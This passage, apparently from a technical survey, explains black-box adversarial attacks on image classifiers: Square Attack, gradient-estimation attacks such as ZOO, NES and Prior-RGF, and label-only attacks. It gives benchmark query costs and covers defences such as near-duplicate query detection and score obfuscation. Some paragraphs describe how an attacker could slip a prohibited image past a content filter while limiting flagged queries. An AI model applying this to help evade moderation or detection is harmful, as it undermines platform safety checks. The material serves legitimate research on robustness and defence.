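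Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this shape is a square, or as close to one as the number of pixels allows. For example, a 3-by-3 filter fits in 4 × 4 = 16 positions inside a 6-by-6 square, which has 36 pixels. With the same number of pixels, it fits in 2 × 7 = 14 positions inside a 4-by-9 rectangle, 10 inside a 3-by-12 rectangle, and none inside a 2-by-18 strip. If the 36 pixels were scattered over the image, they would rarely fill even one position.

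The argument covers only the first layer and the largest possible change, which also requires signs that match the unknown weights. It does not explain why a single sign per channel should work well. The evidence that it does comes from an ablation study in which Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time. They tested the variants on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50 and an L∞ budget of 0.05.

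| Pixels changed per step | Signs | Start | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 401 |
| scattered | one per channel | stripes | 339 |
| square | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 153 |
| rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 |
| square | one per channel | random | 91 |
| square | one per channel | stripes | 73 |

Grouping the pixels into a square makes the largest difference, cutting the average from 339 queries to 73 when the signs are constant within each channel. Constant signs help much more within a square (153 to 73) than among scattered pixels (401 to 339), which suggests that the network reacts to solid patches of colour. Squares are only modestly better than rectangles, as the counts of filter positions would suggest. The striped start reduces the average only from 91 to 73 but the median from 26 to 11, so it mainly speeds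 up attacks on the easy pictures.

Transformers process images differently. ViT-B/16, for example, first cuts the picture into fixed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Krone and colleagues compared Square Attack with their own attack, RIBA, which trains a small network during the attack to predict which perturbations will work. On Inception v3, a convolutional network, Square Attack took a median of 31 queries and RIBA took 66. On ViT-B/16, the medians were 102 for Square Attack and 79 for RIBA. Krone and colleagues attribute the reversal to Square Attack's striped start, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed before vision transformers appeared.

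That explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not run Square Attack on the transformer with a different start. The weakness also appears only in the median. Square Attack still succeeded on 99.9 percent of the pictures for ViT-B/16 and averaged 204 queries, well below RIBA's 311.

Other search rules can use the same squares. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes each perturbation by the positions, sizes and colours of its squares, and searches with ten candidates at once instead of changing a single one.

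### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison uses three convolutional classifiers and at most 10,000 queries per image. The L∞ budget is 0.05 and the L2 budget is 5. Each cell gives the average number of queries per successful attack, followed by the failure rate.

| Attack | Norm | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | L∞ | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | L∞ | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
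| Square Attack | L∞ | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |
| Bandits | L2 | 1,486 (9.8%) | 939 (6.8%) | 511 (10.2%) |
| SimBA-DCT | L2 | 651 (35.5%) | 582 (12.7%) | 452 (7.9%) |
| Square Attack | L2 | 1,100 (7.1%) | 616 (0.7%) | 377 (0.8%) |

SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, was the best earlier L∞ attack. Square Attack needed 1.8 times fewer queries on ResNet-50, 2.4 times fewer on Inception v3 and about 3 times fewer on VGG-16. On VGG-16 its median was a single query, because the initial random stripes changed the label of at least half of the pictures without any further search.

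Independent reruns agree closely. Wang measured averages of 217, 78 and 31 queries on the same three networks, and the attack failed only on Inception v3, where its failure rate was 0.5 percent. Krone and colleagues measured an average of 221 queries on Inception v3. Few results in this literature have been as easy to reproduce, partly because the code is public.

The L2 results are harder to compare, because SimBA's low average query count on Inception v3 leaves out the many pictures on which it failed, while Square Attack's average includes most of those pictures. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only the pictures on which all the attacks succeeded, Square Attack needed the fewest queries.

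Square Attack also needs more queries under the L2 budget than under the L∞ budget, 616 compared with 73 on ResNet-50. Much of this gap arises because the L2 budget is tighter: a full L∞ perturbation has nearly four times the L2 norm that the L2 budget allows.

A few pictures account for most of the queries. Krone and colleagues examined the hardest 5 percent of pictures for each attack on Inception v3. Square Attack averaged 2,779 queries on its hardest pictures and RIBA averaged 2,069, although Square Attack needed fewer queries on most of the others. An owner protecting one photo could therefore need far more queries than the overall average suggests.

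### Results on robust classifiers

Developers can make a classifier more robust by training it on adversarial images. Researchers then report its robust accuracy, the percentage of test images it still labels correctly when an attacker may use the full budget. A stronger attack lowers this percentage.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines Square Attack with three white-box attacks. Square Attack gets one run of 5,000 queries per picture, and a picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

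On most robust classifiers for natural images, the white-box attacks are clearly stronger. A CIFAR-10 network by Madry and others labels 87.1 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Square Attack reduced this to 53.1 percent, and the best white-box component reduced it to 44.3 percent. On a robust ImageNet network, under an L∞ budget of 4 brightness levels out of 255, they reduced accuracy from 63.4 percent to 46.8 and 27.7 percent, respectively. An attacker without the gradient therefore misses many adversarial perturbations.

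Square Attack did better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was the strongest single component on eight of nine networks and tied on the ninth, where accuracy fell to zero. On one network, it lowered robust accuracy to 83.1 percent, while the best white-box component lowered it only to 86.3 percent.

Some defences stop white-box attacks without removing the weakness by making the gradient vanish or point in useless directions, which is called gradient masking. Gradient masking doesn't directly affect Square Attack, which compares only the scores before and after a change. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a method that penalises large scores. Projected gradient descent from a single starting point left 70.6 percent of the digits correctly labelled. With 10,000 restarts it left 5.0 percent, and Square Attack left 2.6 percent.

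The AutoAttack tests include a similar case on CIFAR-10, a network by Xiao and others with an accuracy of 79.3 percent on unaltered pictures. One of the white-box attacks did not lower this accuracy at all. The best white-box attack reduced it to 32.3 percent, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4 percent.

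## How do attacks estimate a gradient they cannot see?

An attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the image very slightly, measuring how much the loss changes, and combining many such measurements. SimBA and Square Attack use each measurement only to accept or reject a change, while gradient estimation also uses how much the loss changed. The attacker can then use the estimate in place of the true gradient in any white-box method, usually projected gradient descent. Below, f(x) is the loss, which the attacker computes from the classifier's scores and wants to lower, and d is the number of values in the image.

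### One value at a time

The most direct method, finite differences, measures the slope of the loss for each value separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built a black-box attack on it. To estimate entry i of the gradient, the attacker raises value i by a small amount h, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. With h = 0.0001, losses of 2.30003 and 2.29997 give a slope of 0.00006 / 0.0002 = 0.3. Chen and colleagues used this value of h, which is only about a fortieth of one brightness level out of 255. As with SimBA's cosine steps, rounding in ordinary image files would force the attacker to use a much larger h, which gives a rougher estimate.

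Estimating each entry of the gradient takes two queries. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so one full gradient takes 393,216 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the same gradient with far less work. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, recalls that computing a whole gradient takes at most about four times as much work as computing the function once.

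The gap exists because a gradient contains d numbers, while each query returns one loss value. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) calls this explanation natural but heuristic. Even for standard convex problems, nobody has settled how the minimum number of queries depends jointly on d and the required accuracy.

In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 values, estimates the gradient for only those values with 256 queries, and then changes them. On large images, it also searches over a smaller noise image, initially 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values), and enlarges it to the size of the photo by interpolation. For difficult images, the attack later moves to finer noise images and concentrates on the regions that have changed most so far.

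Chen and colleagues used the logarithms of the class probabilities in the loss. A well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all of the probability, and logarithms keep that class from dominating the others. The loss also includes the squared L2 norm of the perturbation as a penalty, in place of a fixed perturbation budget.

ZOO's untargeted attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9 percent of 150 ImageNet pictures within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. Its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for a white-box attack that succeeded on every picture. Chen and colleagues tried a targeted attack on only one picture, a bagel they chose because the untargeted attack had failed on it. The targeted attack took 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries, to first make the classifier label the bagel "grand piano".

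On CIFAR-10's small images, the untargeted attack always succeeded, and its perturbations had an average norm of 0.20, close to the white-box attack's 0.18. The slope estimates are therefore accurate enough, but large images are difficult because they require so many of them.

### All values at once

An attacker can instead change every value at the same time, in a random pattern. *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* (2026) traces the study of random directions back to the 1960s. The random gradient-free estimator (RGF) takes its name from Nesterov's paper, whose later journal version is by Nesterov and Spokoiny. It uses q random directions u₁, …, u_q:

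ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [(f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)) / σ] · uᵢ.

The fraction is the slope of the loss along uᵢ, measured over a short distance σ. Multiplying uᵢ by this slope gives uᵢ a large weight if it raises the loss and reverses uᵢ if it lowers the loss.

Suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is (3, 4). The first random direction is (1, 0). Its slope is 3, so it contributes (3, 0). The second is (0.6, −0.8). Its slope is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, so it contributes (−0.84, 1.12). The contributions add up to (2.16, 1.12), which is about 26 degrees from the true gradient. If the two directions had been orthogonal, the contributions would have added up to the exact gradient. Even when the directions overlap, no contribution points away from the gradient, because its dot product with the gradient is the square of its slope (here 9 and 1.96).

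Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used natural evolution strategies (NES). This method lowers the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies of the image, instead of the loss at the image itself. The copies come in pairs, with the same noise added once and subtracted once:

ĝ = (1/2σq) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

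where the entries of each uᵢ come from a normal distribution. Pairing cancels the main effect of curvature, as in ZOO, but it takes 2q queries for q directions, while RGF takes q + 1. In practice the two names overlap. Yeh, Chen and colleagues, in *Attack as the Best Defense*, use paired samples under the name RGF, and apply them to image-to-image models by making the loss a distance between two pictures.

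Neither formula contains d, so the attacker can choose the number of queries per step. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses paired random directions on scanned documents because changing one value at a time would take too many queries on a full page.

The NES attack moves every value in the image by 0.01 according to the sign of its estimated slope, clips the result to the perturbation budget, and estimates the slopes again from 50 new samples. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class, and an L∞ budget of 0.05. It fooled Inception v3 on 99.2 percent of them with a median of 11,550 queries. The attack was allowed up to a million queries per picture, so the test did not measure how well it works with a small query budget. Still, the median is about a thirtieth of what ZOO used for its easier, untargeted attacks.

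### What dimension costs

A standard measure of an estimate's quality is its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For random directions, a short argument gives its size. Scale the true gradient to length 1 and measure it along d orthogonal directions. The squares of the d measurements add up to 1. If the directions are random, no direction is special, so each square averages 1/d. An attacker who measures only q of the directions captures q/d of the squared length on average. The cosine is therefore about

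√(q/d).

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves that the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages exactly q/d, where q is the number of orthogonal random directions and d is the number of values in the image. With 100 directions and 196,608 values, the typical cosine is √(100/196,608), or about 0.023, which puts the estimate almost 89 degrees away from the gradient.

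| Directions | 32 × 32 image | 128 × 128 image | 256 × 256 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.0045 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.0071 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.071 |

Doubling the sides of an image halves the cosine, so the attacker has to measure four times as many directions to restore it. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 on the largest image would take 49,152 directions.

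Independently drawn directions overlap slightly, so they do a little worse than orthogonal ones. With q independent directions in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(q/(d + q − 1)), which follows from a formula in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019). The difference is negligible for 100 directions and would matter only if q were close to d. At q = d, orthogonal directions recover the gradient completely, while independent ones reach a cosine of about 0.71.

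### Why a poor estimate can still work

A small step against an estimate with a positive cosine lowers the loss, only by less than the same step against the true gradient. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show how much less. If the loss is smooth with constant L, as in Square Attack's convergence proof, a step of the best length is guaranteed to lower it by

cos² · ‖∇f‖² / 2L.

The squared cosine is about q/d, so a step based on 100 directions guarantees about 1/1,966 of the progress of a white-box step on the 256 by 256 image. Using ten times as many directions multiplies both the guaranteed progress and the number of queries by ten. Estimating each gradient more carefully therefore doesn't improve the guaranteed progress per query, which is inversely proportional to d.

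Errors from different steps also tend to cancel. Suppose the attacker takes 100 steps of equal length, each estimated from new directions and each with a cosine of 0.023 to the true gradient, which stays the same. The components along the gradient add up to 2.3 step lengths. The remaining components point in unrelated directions, so, like SimBA's orthogonal steps, they combine to only about √100 = 10 step lengths. The total perturbation has a cosine of about 0.22 to the gradient, about ten times that of a single step and about the same as one estimate from 10,000 directions.

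An attack can also stop as soon as the label changes. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how much of the gradient is needed to change it. They kept the correct sign for a random 20 percent of the gradient's values, set the other signs at random, and moved every pixel value by 0.05 in a single step, using these signs for the direction. More than 60 percent of the ImageNet pictures changed label.

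That result supports random directions less strongly than it first appears to. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60 percent of all signs were correct. If the gradient's entries roughly follow a normal distribution, an estimate with a cosine of 0.023 would get only about 50.7 percent of the signs right. A single step based on such an estimate would probably fail, and the attack relies on taking many steps.

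*Prior Convictions* also argues that an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance cannot do much better than NES. The proof compares NES with least squares, which is optimal in that setting, but its bound is loose. For 100 queries and 300,000 values, it allows a gap of 1.25‖∇f‖², more than the two estimators can differ on the measure used. The cosine formulas above support the conclusion better, since they are almost identical when q is much smaller than d.

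### Bandits-TD

Bandits-TD, the attack introduced in *Prior Convictions*, uses two such pieces of knowledge, or priors. The time prior (T) is that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. In NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES discards its estimate after each step, even though most of it is still valid.

The data prior (D) is the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. The attack divides the image into tiles of 6 by 6 pixels and gives every pixel in a tile the same value within each colour channel. An Inception v3 input then has about 7,500 values to estimate instead of 268,203. Estimating 36 times fewer values makes the cosine six times larger by the square-root rule, but tiling loses any detail finer than 6 pixels. Tiling therefore improves the estimate if the tiled version of the true gradient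 has a cosine above one sixth with the original. Ilyas and colleagues found that this cosine, averaged over 5,000 pictures, stays relatively high even for large tiles.

The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only what that action cost. Here the action is a guess v at the gradient, which the attack keeps throughout and corrects a little in each round:

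1. Draw a random pattern u on the tiles.
2. Query the image shifted slightly along v + δu, then along v − δu, where δ is a small number.
3. Add a multiple of u to v, in proportion to the difference between the two losses. If the second loss is higher, the multiple is negative.
4. Move the image one step against v and trim it to the budget.

Each round takes two queries, compared with 50 for an NES step in the targeted test. The attack starts changing the image while it is still improving v, its guess at the gradient.

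Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with at most 10,000 queries each. Under an L∞ budget on Inception v3, NES failed on 22.2 percent of the pictures and averaged 1,735 queries on the rest. Bandits-TD, which uses both priors, failed on 4.6 percent and averaged 1,117. With the time prior alone, the failure rate was 11.6 percent but the average was still 1,781, partly because the attack succeeded on harder pictures. On the pictures that NES could also solve, the time prior alone reduced the average to 1,214, and Bandits-TD reduced it to 703.

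The priors did not help on every classifier. On VGG-16 under an L2 budget, Bandits-TD failed on 17.2 percent of the images, compared with 11.6 percent for NES. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned both attacks on Inception v3 and kept those settings for the other classifiers, which may explain why Bandits-TD did worse on VGG-16.

### Prior-RGF

Prior-RGF, from the 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues, takes its prior from a surrogate. The attacker scales the surrogate's gradient to length 1 and calls it v. Each random direction then leans towards v:

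uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ,

where rᵢ is a random direction of length 1 orthogonal to v. With λ = 1, every direction is v itself, and the attack simply follows the surrogate. With λ = 1/d, the directions are as spread out as in plain RGF. The attacker then queries the target along these directions and combines the answers with the RGF formula, so the target's own scores can correct the surrogate.

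The best λ depends on α, the cosine between the two models' gradients, so the attacker has to estimate α. One query along v gives the slope of the target's loss in that direction, and dividing this slope by the length of the target's gradient gives α. The attack estimates the length from ten more queries in random directions, because the squared slope in a random direction averages ‖∇f‖²/d. It re-estimates the length only every ten steps.

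Even a poor surrogate can save queries. With 50 directions on an Inception v3 input, plain RGF's estimate has a cosine of about 0.014 with the true gradient. The best λ is 1 once α reaches about 0.019, and the attack then follows the surrogate's gradient and saves the 50 queries. In the tests, the surrogate was most useful at the start of an attack. As the image changed, its gradient became less aligned with the target's, and the best λ fell.

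The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image and ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Each cell gives the average number of queries per successful untargeted attack, followed by the success rate.

| Method | Prior | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | none | 1,718 (95.5%) | 969 (98.4%) |
| RGF | none | 1,309 (97.7%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| Bandits-TD | last gradient, tiles | 874 (97.2%) | 512 (96.8%) |
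| RGF | tiles | 910 (99.1%) | 429 (99.7%) |
| Prior-RGF | surrogate | 745 (98.1%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| Prior-RGF | surrogate, tiles | 649 (99.1%) | 232 (99.6%) |

The L2 budget was √(0.001·d), or about 16 for Inception v3. That is more than three times the budget of 5 in the Square Attack comparison, so the two tests' query counts can't be compared. In this test, plain RGF with tiles did about as well as Bandits-TD, which suggests that much of the strength of Bandits-TD comes from the tiles. The surrogate helped more on ResNet-50 than on Inception v3, probably because ResNet-50 is a smaller version of the surrogate, ResNet-152.

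The surrogate also helped when the target altered each input at random before classifying it, a defence that makes small differences in the loss unreliable. Under this defence, RGF succeeded on 19.5 percent of the pictures and Prior-RGF on 60.4 percent.

In their 2021 analysis, Cheng and colleagues treat the prior as one more direction to measure, orthogonal to the random ones. The squared cosine then averages

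α² + (1 − α²) · q/(d − 1),

which is never below the q/d of plain RGF. A useless prior therefore wastes one query per step and does no other harm. The same formula applies when the prior is the previous gradient estimate, as in Bandits-TD, so an attacker without a surrogate can still use it.

Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks on classifiers need fewer queries and smaller perturbations when they use a surrogate model, as Prior-RGF does. A surrogate is easy to find for an ImageNet classifier because many trained networks are public, but the owner of a photo will rarely have one for an image-to-image model.

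## How many queries does attacking a classifier take, and what do they cost?

On small images, the best current attacks that use a classifier's scores can change its label with a median of a few dozen queries or fewer. An attacker who sees only labels and is trying to force a particular label on a larger photo often fails even after 5,000 queries. Published figures vary partly because some attacks are harder and partly because researchers count differently.

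### How counting changes the ranking

Suppose two attacks try to change the labels of the same five images, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 9,000 |
| Attack B | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | fails |

Attack A is better than attack B on every image. But if the average covers only successful attacks, A averages 1,900 queries and B averages 450, because B's failure is excluded. If a failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, B's average rises to 2,360, which is worse than A's. The median over successes is also better for A, at 150 queries compared with 450 for B. With a budget of 1,000 queries, A would fail on the fifth image, and its average over successes would fall from 1,900 to 125 without any change to the attack.

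Query counts are commonly averaged over successful attacks only, which can hide very large differences in success rate. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use only the classifier's predicted labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Their own attack, GuidedRay, and an older one, RayS, averaged 2,287 and 2,288 queries per success, but GuidedRay succeeded on 30.4 percent of the images and RayS on 3.0 percent. Yuan and colleagues therefore print the success rate next to every average.

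A fairer figure is the number of queries an attacker spends for each success, including those wasted on failures. If m is the average over successes, s the success rate and B the budget, and if every failed attack uses its whole budget, this figure is

m + B · (1 − s)/s.

When B is 5,000, it comes to about 13,700 queries for GuidedRay and 164,000 for RayS. Zheng and colleagues divide m by s when they compare classifiers, a simpler correction that penalises failures but leaves out the queries spent on them.

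The choice between mean and median matters because query counts are skewed. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, BlackboxBench, two gradient-estimating attacks, Bandits and NP-attack, averaged 156 and 312 queries respectively against ResNet-50. Their medians were 63 and 24, which reverses the order. Guo and colleagues consider the median more representative for such distributions. It does describe a typical image better, but the total number of queries for many images depends on the mean.

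The result for a single photo can differ a lot from either figure. When Zheng and colleagues drew five different samples of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the overall results hardly changed, but results for individual pictures within a class varied widely. The pictures that were hard to attack tended to lie far from any boundary between classes.

The perturbation budget can matter as much as the choice of attack. Zheng and colleagues varied the L∞ budget from 1 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. At the smallest budget, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31 percent of the pictures, while at the largest, every attack except NES reached 100 percent.

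### What the benchmark shows

BlackboxBench limits all attacks to perturbations of 0.03 in L∞ or 3 in L2. It allows 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one, because most targeted attacks fail completely with 10,000. The table gives the leaderboard's results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which appear to be for the L∞ limit. The leaderboard's tables have no captions, so this is inferred from their order and the attacks in each. Each cell gives the average and median number of queries per successful attack, followed by the success rate.

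| Attack | Attacker sees | Untargeted, L∞ | Targeted, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | scores, surrogate | 38 / 1 / 100% | 158 / 64 / 100% |
| PPBA | scores | 65 / 16 / 99.1% | 490 / 267 / 100% |
| Square Attack | scores | 79 / 26 / 98.6% | 605 / 389 / 100% |
| NES | scores | 395 / 190 / 99.8% | 2,436 / 1,365 / 97.8% |
| Sign Flip | label | 203 / 120 / 100% | 2,083 / 1,298 / 100% |
| RayS | label | 512 / 339 / 100% | 1,982 / 1,254 / 100% |
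| HSJA | label | 1,906 / 1,025 / 91% | 3,890 / 3,209 / 88% |

The average number of queries is two to ten times as large when the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, depending on the attack. Among attacks without a surrogate, the best one that uses only labels needs about three times as many queries as the best one that uses scores in the untargeted column, and about four times as many in the targeted column. The choice of attack also matters, since RayS needs fewer queries for a targeted attack than NES, even though RayS uses only labels and NES uses scores.

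Attacking with only the label takes more queries because the label stays the same until the image crosses a boundary between classes. A score that falls from 0.900 to 0.897 shows that a change helped, whereas the label is "cat" both times. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that the attacker knows neither the distance nor the direction to a suitable image. Many label-only attacks, like the boundary attack, therefore start from a misclassified image and move it towards the original photo until the label flips. Repeated halving finds that point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images in ten queries. The attacker then tries small random shifts around it, and each answer reveals only which side of the boundary the shifted image is on.

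Targeted label-only attacks must also find a starting point in the target class. Yuan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with directions that raise or lower each pixel value by the same amount. When they took the pattern of increases and decreases from a photo outside the target class, only 0.5 percent of directions ever reached that class, compared with 10.1 percent when they used a photo of the target class.

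GuidedRay uses this difference. It alters a photo of the target class by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours, and tests each resulting direction with a single query. Once a direction works, GuidedRay flips its signs one image block at a time, as RayS does, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer.

Within 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images but only 40.2 percent of ImageNet images, even though the L∞ budget for ImageNet was 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range. HSJA succeeded on 35.5 percent of the ImageNet images and RayS on none. When GuidedRay had 30 images of the target class instead of one, its success rate rose to 77.4 percent. The small gap on CIFAR-10 between attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels therefore does not reliably predict the gap on larger images.

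The leaderboard also shows how much a surrogate can reduce the number of queries. MCG's median was 1 query, so its first query succeeded on at least half of the images. CISA, a label-only attack that uses a surrogate, averaged 256 queries under the L2 budget, fewer than any score-based attack on the leaderboard for that setting.

A median of 1 also suggests that much of the benefit comes from transfer rather than from the search that follows. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, supports this. It tested attacks that combine several surrogates, across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that refining the perturbation with queries to the target helped little or not at all. That result does not cover attacks such as Prior-RGF, which use a surrogate mainly to guide the queries.

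Newer classifiers are also somewhat harder to attack. Zheng and colleagues found that most attacks needed more queries or succeeded less often on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother, less fragmented boundaries between classes, which they saw in plots around a few sample images.

### From queries to money and time

At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, an attack with 100,000 queries cost $150 per picture. Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with only one other attack on Google's service, because testing each additional attack on their 50 pictures would have cost up to $7,500.

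At the same price, the average untargeted Square Attack on CIFAR-10 would cost 12 cents and the average targeted HSJA attack $5.84. ZOO's 3.9 million queries for one bagel image would cost about $5,900. On CIFAR-100, the average over successful attacks alone suggests a cost of $3.43 per success for both GuidedRay and RayS, but including failed attacks raises it to about $21 for GuidedRay and $246 for RayS.

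Rate limits slow down attacks that need many queries. At one query per second, 100,000 queries take almost 28 hours. At 1,000 queries a day, they take 100 days, while an attack that needs 79 queries can finish on the first day.

Delays also affect some methods more than others. In SimBA and Square Attack, each query normally depends on the answer to the previous one. NES can send all 50 queries of a step at once if the service accepts them in parallel. At one second per answer, its median of 11,550 queries for targeted attacks on ImageNet would then take about four minutes, instead of more than three hours one at a time.

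The discussion so far has assumed that every query costs the same, but a service that screens uploads for prohibited content may suspend an account after a few flagged images. Each flagged query then brings the attacker closer to losing the account, which matters far more than the query's fee. Someone trying to get a prohibited image past the filter starts with an image that the filter flags, so a score-based search from that image has every query flagged until it succeeds.

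If flagged queries cost the attacker extra, the cheapest search may use more queries. Suppose a label-only attacker is looking for the boundary among 1,000 points on a line between an allowed image and a prohibited one. Repeated halving takes about 10 queries, of which perhaps 5 are flagged. Moving step by step from the allowed end takes about 500 on average, but only the last is flagged. At Google's 2019 price, the extra 490 queries cost 74 cents and avoid four flags, so the slow search is cheaper if each flag costs more than about 18 cents. This doesn't apply to a service that labels animals or furniture, because no label is suspicious. Such a service may still flag the pattern of queries.

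### Detecting near-identical queries

The queries in an attack look alike. Two consecutive images from the pixel version of SimBA, for example, usually differ in only one or two of their 150,528 color values. Ordinary users rarely send hundreds of almost identical pictures, so a service can look for sequences of them as a sign of an attack.

Detectors compare a short fingerprint of each new image with those of earlier images, because comparing full images would be slow and would require the service to store its users' pictures. One way to compute a fingerprint is to round the pixel values, cut the image into many overlapping pieces and turn each piece into a code with a one-way function. A small change to the image leaves most of the codes intact. If a new fingerprint shares too many codes with an old one, the service can reject the query or block the account.

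Detection can stop both score-based and label-based attacks long before they reach their query budgets. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) points out that detection in effect limits the number of queries, which makes query efficiency more important to the attacker than speed. Detection also favors methods whose queries differ more from one another, though larger differences can make the search less precise.

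A detector with a strict threshold will also flag people who upload video frames or several shots of the same scene, and a detector that checks each account separately can miss queries spread over many accounts. Developers of several recent detectors reported that an attack designed to evade detection never succeeded, but later tests found that some of these detectors fail against perturbations limited in the L∞ norm.

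### Returning misleading scores

A service can also let the queries through but make the answers less useful. The simplest way is to add random noise to each input. A search that compares two versions of an image using one score for each will then often keep a bad change or reject a good one.

On the BlackboxBench leaderboard, this defence hurt SimBA much more than NES. Under the L2 budget, both attacks succeeded on about 99 percent of images against the ordinary ResNet-50. Against the classifier with noise, SimBA succeeded on 45.6 percent and NES on 91.0 percent. A likely reason is that NES averages many measurements in each step, so random errors partly cancel. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, criticise random defences in general for this weakness to averaging. However, halving the error by averaging takes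 four times as many queries.

Other defences change the scores by a fixed rule without changing the predicted label. One of them, "Adversarial Attack on Attackers" (AAA), changes the margin between the top two scores. Its simplest version divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each. With τ = 1, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 2.8 to 2.2 sees the reported margin rise from 2.2 to 2.8, and so discards a useful change.

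Zheng and colleagues called AAA an ideal lightweight defence after testing it against standard attacks. But an attacker who knows about the reversal can keep the changes that appear to hinder the attack. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this. Fu and colleagues got around that version by searching first for lower margins and then for higher ones, switching whenever progress stopped. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7 to 41.5 percent.

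Fu and colleagues' own defence, Dashed Line Defense, breaks each interval into many narrow pieces that alternate between two rules. Under one rule, a lower true margin produces a lower reported margin, and under the other it produces a higher one. For instance, with τ = 1 and one possible choice of settings, true margins of 2.35, 2.25 and 2.15 appear as about 2.55, 2.23 and 2.41, so the reported margin rises at the last step even though the attacker is still making progress. Fu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed higher with this defence than with AAA, even against attacks adapted to Dashed Line Defense, but they considered only untargeted attacks.

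Javeri and colleagues use the model's gradients to choose the altered scores, so that the slope an attacker measures points as far as possible from the useful direction. Repeating a query and averaging the answers does not remove the alteration, because it is not random. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the defense substantially reduced the success of four score-based attacks without changing any top label. Its drawback is that the service has to compute gradients to answer queries, whereas Dashed Line Defense only adjusts the finished scores.

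All of these fixed rules preserve the label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and switch to a label-only attack, which Fu and colleagues say their defence neither helps nor hinders. Misleading scores can therefore raise the number of queries an attacker needs only to the number a label-only attack needs. On CIFAR-10, that is roughly three or four times as many as the best score-based attack without a surrogate needs. On larger photos, the increase may be considerably greater, especially for targeted attacks.

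## What has to change when the output is an image?

An editor returns a picture instead of scores, so the attacker has to compute a number from the picture to guide the search, and decide which value is good enough. Attacks on classifiers rely on three things that an editor lacks:

- A class score. An editor gives no probabilities that could rise or fall.
- A decision boundary. The boundary attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a mislabelled image and follows the border between labels. An editor has no such border, because its output changes gradually.
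- A natural stopping point. An attack on a classifier ends when the label changes, but an edit can always be a little weaker or an output a little more distorted.

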